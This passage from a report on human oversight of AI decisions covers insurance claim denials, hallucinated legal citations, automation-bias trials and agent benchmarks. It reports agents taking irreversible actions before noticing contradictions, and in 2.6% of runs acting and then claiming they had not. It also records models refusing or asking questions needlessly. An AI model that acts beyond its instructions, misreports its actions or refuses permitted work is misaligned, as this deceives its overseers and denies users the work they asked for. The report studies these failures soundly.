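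Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told the reporters. Cigna has defended the process as a way to pay routine claims faster and has pointed out that patients had already received the care, though a denial could still leave them with the bill.

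In Baum and Laux's terms, each doctor was a gate, because no denial went out without a click. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor's training could not make the decision more accurate. Whoever wrote the list at Cigna had already made the real decision. Deciding from a list might be reasonable when a diagnosis never justifies a certain test. It fails when a patient has an unusual reason for the test, because that reason is in the file and the doctor does not open it.

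Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed their claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to go ahead (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed their claims for denied benefits but let them revise those claims (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also found that three of the patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

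In August, both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that removed another patient and left two named plaintiffs. On 30 October 2026, those two asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). More than three years after the case began, the court had still not decided who could sue together or whether Cigna's use of PxDx was unlawful.

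California's restriction on denials would not by itself have stopped PxDx, because licensed doctors signed its denials. An insurer or regulator would also have to check whether reviewers open the files and how long they spend on them.

### What lawyers have to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Those duties include competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts and supervision of staff. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the opinion ties the level of verification to the tool and the task, and tells managing lawyers to set clear policies. The opinion is advisory, but courts enforce similar duties through their own rules.

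Some courts have since become more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state amended its court rules in 2026 to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it.

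The rules matter because language models invent cases that look real. In the New York case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment in February 2026, so his client lost the case. In October the judge also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in another attorney's fees and costs. At five minutes per citation, checking all 60 by hand would have taken five hours.

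In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing anyone before it. Her submissions cited nonexistent cases, made-up paragraphs from real judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument. The court said that even a "cursory" check of its database would have revealed many of the errors, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026).

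*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions worldwide that address such material. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States. In December 2025 it contained 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill AI found that American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October. Among lawyers' cases with a recorded sum of money, the median was $3,000.

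These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI without a problem or made errors that went unnoticed. Some of the growth may also come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for errors. The database includes warnings, so a listed case may not have ended in a penalty.

Specialist products reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The products have changed since those tests, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with errors by a lawyer who had used a tool sold by a major legal publisher.

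Part of the check doesn't need a lawyer. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Software can look up a citation in an official database and search a judgment for a quotation. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument requires someone who can read the case and understands the dispute. A law firm could therefore automate the searches and save the lawyer's time for that decision, though the lawyer would remain responsible for the filing.

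### Published text and editorial responsibility

The European Union has a lighter rule for publishers. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, anyone who publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or altered it. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the omnibus that postponed the high-risk rules did not postpone it.

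A health website can therefore choose between labelling an article and reviewing it, but neither guarantees that the article is safe. A reader who sees a label can't tell whether the dose is correct, and the exception doesn't require the reviewer to have medical training. An editor could meet the exception's terms by checking the text's style and taking responsibility for publication. For the leaflet on cholesterol drugs, the publisher would still need its own rule that a pharmacist approves the doses.

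Article 50 also doesn't cover a private letter recommending a dose to one patient, because nobody publishes it. Such a letter needs a qualified reviewer more than published text does, but whether it must have one depends on the laws that govern medical practice.

### People who cannot afford a professional

Requiring review by a qualified person can keep useful information from people who can't pay for the review. The cost rule compares an agent acting alone with a person deciding, but it omits a third possible outcome, in which someone who can't afford a lawyer gets no advice at all.

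Suppose a self-employed translator has a claim for $20,000 in unpaid fees and must send a notice before a deadline. Suppose also that her chance of getting the notice wrong and losing the claim is 40% with no advice, 10% with unreviewed AI advice, and 1% with a lawyer who charges $600. Including the lawyer's fee, the expected cost is $8,000 with no advice, $2,000 with AI and $800 with the lawyer, so she should hire the lawyer if she can afford to. If she can't, a rule that forbids unreviewed AI advice makes her $6,000 worse off on average. For a claim of $2,000, AI is the cheapest option even if she can afford the lawyer, with an expected cost of $200 compared with $620.

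The argument is weaker if the AI is less accurate than she thinks, or if it stops her from going to a free legal clinic. Evidence from the courts is mixed. In August 2026, the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court observed that people without lawyers were filing documents that were better written but contained more fictitious references, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). Courts then have to check those references one by one, so unreviewed advice also creates work for other people.

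By 4 November, a Canadian database listed 284 decisions about problematic uses of AI. In one analysis of the data, 83% of the decisions examined involved people representing themselves. The share in the United States is about 60%. These databases omit self-represented people whose AI-assisted filings were accurate, so they record much of the harm and almost none of the benefit.

The FDA says it supports wider access to safe and effective decision software for patients, although it still treats that software as a device. Illinois lawmakers were more worried about people mistaking a chatbot for a qualified therapist. According to the law firm HeplerBroom, the state's law allows some self-help tools as long as they do not claim to provide therapy. Whether the law helps people on balance depends on how many of those who lose a therapy chatbot see a therapist instead, and how many go without help.

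Cheaper checks can reduce the conflict between safety and access. In 230 of the 284 Canadian decisions, someone had cited a case that did not exist. A drafting tool could look up every citation in a free public database and remove those it can't find, at almost no cost to the user. The translator would still have to judge whether the remaining cases support her claim.

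## Experiments on human reviewers and on systems that ask for help

Reserving a decision for a human helps only if the person decides better than the system and the right cases reach that person. A pharmacist who checks leaflets, for example, protects readers only if she catches the software's mistakes, and she can check only the leaflets that reach her. Researchers have tested how well people, mostly doctors, correct AI advice and how reliably AI agents stop and ask for help.

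### Whether a person improves on the system

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. They averaged 370 results from different tasks using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

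People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as at an approval gate.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers produced both results with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better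 at knowing when to overrule the AI.

This fits the cost rule, in which a review is worth paying for only if the person's error rate, *h*, is lower than the agent's, *p*. A reviewer at an approval gate has seen the AI's answer, so *h* should be measured in people who have seen it too. Those people got 10% of the birds wrong, compared with 19% for people who worked alone.

Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models, but newer trials have given similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. According to *AI Consilium*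 (2026), a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI helped doctors diagnose more accurately, but again doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. For every question, the physician first answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a system the researchers had built on Llama-4 Scout, and could change the first answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

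The paper's counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right, usually because they kept their own mistaken answer. In the cost rule, *p* is 12.5% and *h* is 17.4%, so having a physician decide would make the results worse whatever the stakes. However, these were exam-style questions, which suit a language model because they contain all the information needed to answer them. A physician with a real patient can also look at the skin and ask about it.

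### How often people follow wrong advice

Some researchers insert errors into AI advice to see what people do when it is wrong, which average accuracy doesn't show. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

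Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The scores cover all six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did.

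The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

Wrong AI suggestions also mislead experienced reviewers, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

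*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller difference between experts and non-experts who judged tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and crowdworkers 75.5%. Both groups made fewer such errors without an AI suggestion.

People gave in less often in experiments where they had already recorded their own answer. In the dermatology study, physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then received AI advice. The advice moved their estimates across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and replacing a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but this rate is hard to compare with the others because the 560 include all the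 cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert.

### What helps reviewers catch errors

There is only thin evidence that asking people to decide before they see the recommendation improves their decisions. Neither the dermatology study nor the tumour study included a group that saw the advice from the start. The trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but this does not establish that one order is better. Recording a first answer does let a company count how often its reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one, at least for decisions where the right answer eventually becomes known.

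Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased recommendations.

Citations, which a reviewer can check, had a mixed effect in the dermatology study. Physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's right one in 76.9% of cases when they thought a citation supported it, and in 34.0% when they did not. But when CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer dropped it in 15 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support CORA, and in 2 of 25 if none did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, a purchasing manager could easily make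 the same mistake. If an agent wrongly recommends terminating a contract and accurately cites five delivery records, a manager who checks the citations will find nothing wrong with them.

A more successful remedy was to warn reviewers which cases to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

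The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could be responsible. The remedy also depends on the other models detecting the error. In the vendor example, they would also lack information about the telephone call, so the light would probably be green.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) provides some evidence for this worry. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and all of them together found 93, so using several systems helps. But the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which could make a pooled list of errors slow to check.

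Reviewers may also do better if they check specific points instead of approving a whole recommendation. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on debt cases in which a court may rule for the creditor without hearing the debtor. An AI assistant helped users check each legal requirement separately and cited the relevant documents. Accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, and review time fell by more than 25%. Users made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. Users could find these answers in the case file, which is not true of business questions such as whether a vendor deserves another chance.

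*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an American food-aid programme in which AI flags cases for people to review. If reviewers correctly fix 60% of the real errors they receive, reviewing only flagged cases lets 17 jurisdictions reach their target. Adding ordinary review of other cases raises this to 24. If reviewers fix every real error they receive, the figures are 21 and 27. Ordinary review still helps because some kinds of error never trigger a flag. This suggests that a company should keep reviewing some cases that its system does not flag. The simulation does not show that people review better when they have fewer cases, because its correction rates are assumptions.

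*Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines how much to check within one case. Its reviewer was another AI, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results don't directly measure how people perform. The reviewer could look up lines in a company's financial statements to find a planted error. It caught 32% of errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours (600 minutes). Checking every line takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 divided by 600). When errors are rarer, one well-chosen lookup may save more time than nine.

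A company can plant known errors in the material its reviewers check to measure how many they catch. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of planted errors overall, including 55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. They often noticed a problem without acting on it, and revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one. *EduPanel* used planted errors only to measure reviewers, so it does not show that planting errors makes people more careful.

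### A measured error rate in the vendor case

The vendor example assumed that the purchasing manager was wrong 2% of the time. Suppose instead that she catches 44% of wrongful terminations and objects to 10% of justified ones, like the experts in *EduPanel*. The agent is still wrong in 5% of cases, a wrongful termination costs $400,000, and a review costs $1,000. Assume, as in the earlier example, that refusing a justified termination costs $100,000 in further delays because the company keeps a bad vendor.

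The outcome depends on what happens when the manager objects. She could simply refuse, in which case the contract continues. Or her objection could lead to a telephone call, which costs another $1,000 and is assumed, for simplicity, to always reveal the truth.

| Arrangement | Wrongful terminations | Bad vendors kept | Reviews and calls | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
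| The manager's objection ends the matter | $11,200 | $9,500 | $1,000 | $21,700 |
| The manager's objection leads to a call | $11,200 | $0 | $1,117 | $12,317 |

With the assumed 2% error rate, the manager's decision had an expected cost of $9,000, and the company reserved it for her. With the measured rates and a simple refusal, the company should instead let the agent act alone, mostly because of her false alarms. The agent is right 95% of the time, so if she objects to a tenth of its correct proposals, she affects 9.5% of all cases, while the wrongful terminations she prevents make up only 2.2%.

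If an objection leads to a call, the manager's review becomes worthwhile again, because she would then need to catch only about 5.5% of the agent's errors. A company with imperfect reviewers should therefore treat an objection as a reason to find out more before making the final choice.

These rates come from experts who rate teaching videos, so they are only a stand-in for the rates among purchasing managers, which the company would have to measure itself. With six terminations a year, it could measure them only by giving managers test cases.

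### What the experiments leave out

Errors are far more common in experiments than in most real work. Half of the recommendations given to some physicians in Pakistan were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% contained hallucinations and 3.45% contained omissions. A doctor who reads 20 such summaries a day would see an invented statement about every three or four days. Months of mostly accurate summaries may make her less watchful than a participant who has just seen an obvious mistake, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in real work than in experiments.

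Participants usually have more time as well. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. *Stuck on Suggestions* did vary the time available. Experts abandoned a correct judgement in about 7% of all assessments with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger under pressure. They were under pressure only for a short session, though, which is different from clearing a queue every day for a year.

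Authority and accountability could change the results in either direction. A participant in an experiment can freely reject the AI's advice, whereas a purchasing manager may have to explain to her boss why she overruled a system the company paid for. But she may also take more care because a mistake has real consequences. Field studies are less alarming than the laboratory ones. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell them apart, which suggests the doctors were not copying the assessments. But the comparison covers the notes as a whole, so it could miss a few harmful cases. For courts, *Man and machine* (2026) reports that the first randomised trial of algorithmic advice to judges found no effect, and that several other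 studies found frequent overrides.

Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reviewers can also seem ineffective because the software doesn't show them the evidence they need.

The most important omission here is private knowledge. In nearly all of these experiments, the reviewer sees the same facts as the AI, whereas the purchasing manager knows about the telephone call. The experiments are therefore good evidence against relying on a reviewer who only reads the agent's file, but they provide little evidence about a reviewer who knows something the agent doesn't. Also, nobody in them decided whether to end a contract.

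### Whether agents stop when they should

An approval gate sends every action of a certain kind to a person. Escalating individual cases is less reliable, because the agent has to detect that something is wrong. The tests with missing paragraphs and ambiguous questions showed that its confidence is a poor guide to this. Researchers have recently begun to test agents' actions rather than their confidence.

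*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs and should go ahead. The other version differs in a single detail, such as a missing value, contradictory instructions, two records that disagree, or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask instead. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

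The researchers tested 17 models. None passed 60% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The table shows the average and the results for three of the models.

| Model | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

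Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same overall score, but a company would need to supervise them differently. Gemini more often goes ahead when it should stop, while Claude more often fails to complete a task it should have completed, including cases where it asked or refused needlessly. Opus 4.7 was the only model better at stopping than at acting.

Models did worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted, passing 28% of those pairs on average, and best when they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67%. Their scores for high-stakes actions averaged about 36%. Agents were also no more careful when they could change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing records, sending messages or similar actions, and in 61.8% of tasks that were only requests for information. To apply the criterion of reserving decisions when stakes and uncertainty are high,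 agents would therefore have to recognise two conditions that they recognised unreliably.

In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared only during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output. Several models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. In 2.6% of all runs where the agent should have stopped, it took the action and then claimed that it had not. A person reading only the agent's final message would have no reason to look further. The equivalent in purchasing is an agent that sends the termination notice, finds the email with the new dates, and reports that it has put the case on hold.

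Greater ability at tasks did not reliably bring better judgement about when to stop, though newer models may do better. Across successive versions, the Claude and Gemini models improved at stopping, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models improved at acting but got worse at stopping. The test was limited because software generated the tasks and environments, another model judged the agents' replies, and each agent tried each task only once. However, human checkers rated 94% to 98% of a sample of the tasks as well designed, and part of the score came from a simple log of the agents' actions.

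It is safer to put an approval gate on the tool that sends termination notices, because the gate works whether or not the agent recognizes the problem.

### How often agents ask, and what they ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and tested each in 100 sessions on tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Not every session needed a question, because the test material includes tasks that an agent can complete without the missing information. But the two models that did ask tended to ask late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question after 43% of its actions and Claude after 50%. By then, a purchasing agent could already have paused a vendor's orders.

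Telling a model to ask more questions does not easily solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with suitable instructions either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Constant requests waste the reviewer's time and encourage approval fatigue, while vague questions can look cautious but achieve nothing. *When and What to Ask* (2026) tests for vague questions by simulating a user who reveals only what the model explicitly requests. An agent that asks this user "Is there anything else I should know about this vendor?" would learn nothing about the delivery dates.

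Li and colleagues propose training models to ask better, with a reward for each question based on how much the user's reply helps:

$$\text{gain} = \log p(y^{*} \mid \text{query}, \text{reply}) - \log p(y^{*} \mid \text{query})$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the correct answer, and a separate, unchanging model supplies the probabilities. The gain is about 1.4 if the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, and zero if the probability stays the same. A further reward or penalty at the end depends on whether the query was ambiguous, which discourages needless questions.

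This resembles the value of information but differs in two ways that matter for business decisions. Training requires examples with a known correct answer, which a company rarely has for terminated contracts. The gain also doesn't reflect how much harm a wrong answer would do. A question about a report's layout gets the same reward as one about a vendor's delivery dates if both replies raise the probability of the correct answer by the same amount.

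## Interviews, surveys and records of systems in use

In the experiments, researchers chose the tasks and usually knew the right answers. Evidence about ordinary work comes from interviews with executives, surveys of users, and records of what agents and their users do. Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell the systems, and little of it shows how many decisions were wrong.

### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

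*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, proposes an "AI Decision Matrix" for dividing decisions between people and AI. MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, held 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law.

The matrix's two axes are ambiguity and risk. A decision is ambiguous if the data allow several reasonable answers. It is risky if a mistake would do serious financial, operational or reputational damage, which is often hard to reverse. The examples in the table come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

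| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Recommended arrangement | Example at One New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate it, with a person watching for patterns | Grouping customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Set limits for the AI, with people monitoring it and handling exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Let staff experiment with AI and judge the results | Generating ideas for a campaign |
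| Strategic | High | High | A person decides, with analysis from AI | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

The most surprising advice is to let AI make some decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. One New Zealand's AI agents resolve more than 60% of customers' questions in its app. Before automating this work, its leaders made it a firm rule that the company must never get a customer's price wrong. They use that rule to decide which requests need a person, and they release each agent to a small group first. They concluded that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it.

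A guardrail of this kind can do a reviewer's job with almost no added work or delay. Software can compare a quoted price with the price list in a fraction of a second, and a person who repeated the check would find few further errors, but this is possible only because the right price is on record.

The matrix puts a person clearly in charge only when a decision is both ambiguous and risky, so it has the same weakness as other rules that require both conditions. It would let a publisher automate, within limits, the release of the leaflet on drug doses, because the official label settles most questions about a dose and leaves little ambiguity.

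How ambiguous a decision looks also depends on what the person classifying it knows. Five late deliveries may seem to justify terminating a vendor, but not to a manager who remembers agreeing to later dates by phone. A company that classifies decisions using only its database could therefore put terminations in the wrong category. It should first check whether the facts that settle such cases are usually recorded.

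One New Zealand is also letting agents make more decisions. Fifteen agents analyse its network data, and people decide how to manage power because the choice involves trade-offs between reliability, customer experience and cost. But the company has gradually introduced more "closed-loop" automation, in which agents act on their own analysis, and its marketing teams are developing campaigns that agents would run from start to finish. MIT CISR notes that this raises new governance questions, but gives no error rate at which a company could safely hand over more decisions.

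The company also gives every agent a named owner who is accountable for its results. The chief financial officer, for example, owned an agent that reconciles financial records. In practice, this lets a person answer for a policy without making each decision.

These interviews show how some adopters think about the problem, but they can't show that the matrix leads to better decisions. The executives described their own programmes, and nobody compared their companies with others that divided decisions differently. One New Zealand reports that grouping customers took 60% less time with an agent, but this doesn't show whether the groups were right. The company also approved the material about itself, and member companies fund MIT CISR's research.

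### What business users want to confirm

*A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) reports that 95% of survey participants endorsed the statement "A human always has to confirm before an agent takes a critical (business) decision."

The survey had 22 participants, so 95% probably means 21 people. Most participants were software developers, software architects, product owners or data scientists, and they filled in a paper questionnaire at a workshop on working with AI agents. The three researchers work for SAP, a large supplier of business software. The result is therefore weak evidence of what purchasing managers, nurses or payroll clerks want.

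The main problem is the word "critical", and a larger sample would not solve it. Someone who takes it to mean "important enough for a person to check" can hardly disagree with the statement. In twelve follow-up interviews, people gave examples of critical decisions: spending above a set limit, affecting business results, choosing a long-term supplier, or affecting employees. These examples all concern stakes rather than how likely the agent is to be wrong. "Affecting business results" could also cover almost anything a company does.

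The questionnaire also didn't require participants to weigh confirmation against the time and effort it takes, for example by choosing between approving a decision and getting it an hour sooner, or by stating how many requests they would accept in a day. Only 40% required a person always to remain accountable for an agent's decisions and actions, so more than half wanted someone to confirm critical decisions but didn't require this accountability.

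In *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (2026), the same researchers had 107 people with experience of AI at work make 1,139 choices between versions of a screen from an agent that helps a logistics employee load trucks. Detailed information about the agent's reasoning, next steps and sources made people 38 percentage points more likely to choose a screen. A warning on low-confidence recommendations added 22 points. A button to stop or pause the agent added 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

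In the questionnaire, however, 86% had required the ability to intervene, override the agent or switch it off. People may call a control essential and then give it little weight when they compare products. The experiment didn't test the 95% figure directly, because none of the screens varied whether the agent waited for approval. It also measured which design people preferred, not which one helped them load trucks correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying an AI's confidence made no significant difference to performance on average, so users may like a warning that does little to improve their decisions.

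### How often agents act without a person

Usage records show what people do when approving an action takes up their own time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file or sending a message) made by customers' agents. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classified each call from the surrounding text. Based on these classifications, 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.

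To protect customers' privacy, the researchers did not inspect the underlying conversations. In checks on other data, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

The 0.8% figure is a share of actions, not of decisions, so it is less reassuring than it looks. A purchasing agent that opened 124 records and then sent one termination notice in each case would have the same rate, although every case ended with a notice nobody could withdraw. Stein found that most of the tools people download can change something. Irreversible calls can still be rare, partly because agents read a great deal before they act and partly because people can undo many of the changes, such as edits to a file.

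The averages also don't show whether a person approved the irreversible calls. The sample contained about 8,000 irreversible calls and about 270,000 calls with no person involved. Based on those figures alone, people could have been involved in anywhere from none to all of the irreversible calls.

Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The researchers couldn't tell real actions from tests. Several of the riskiest groups of calls appeared to be security exercises, while others involved tasks such as retrieving patients' medical records. So the study is better evidence about programmers than about companies that let agents end contracts or release medical advice.

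In Claude's analysis, people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. New users turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them had moved from what Baum and Laux call a gate, approving each action in advance, to a switch, stopping the agent while it worked.

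The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. A typical turn lasts only about 45 seconds, but a programmer who steps in too late can still test the code before releasing it. A purchasing manager would have about a second to stop an agent from sending a termination notice. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may differ in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

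Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval in 11%. The researchers warn that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it benefits from that conclusion. The evidence supports the conclusion for routine programming, but a rule that reserved only termination notices for humans would create far less friction.

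### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

If nearly all commands are safe, careful and careless reviewers will both approve nearly all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 commands submitted for approval are dangerous, and that users reject 3,000, mostly because they want something done differently. If those rejections include 14 of the dangerous commands, the approval rate is 97%. If users also rejected the other 86, it would be 96.9%. When dangerous commands are this rare, the approval rate is almost useless for estimating how many of them people catch.

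Anthropic had a research firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

This is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than that in the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

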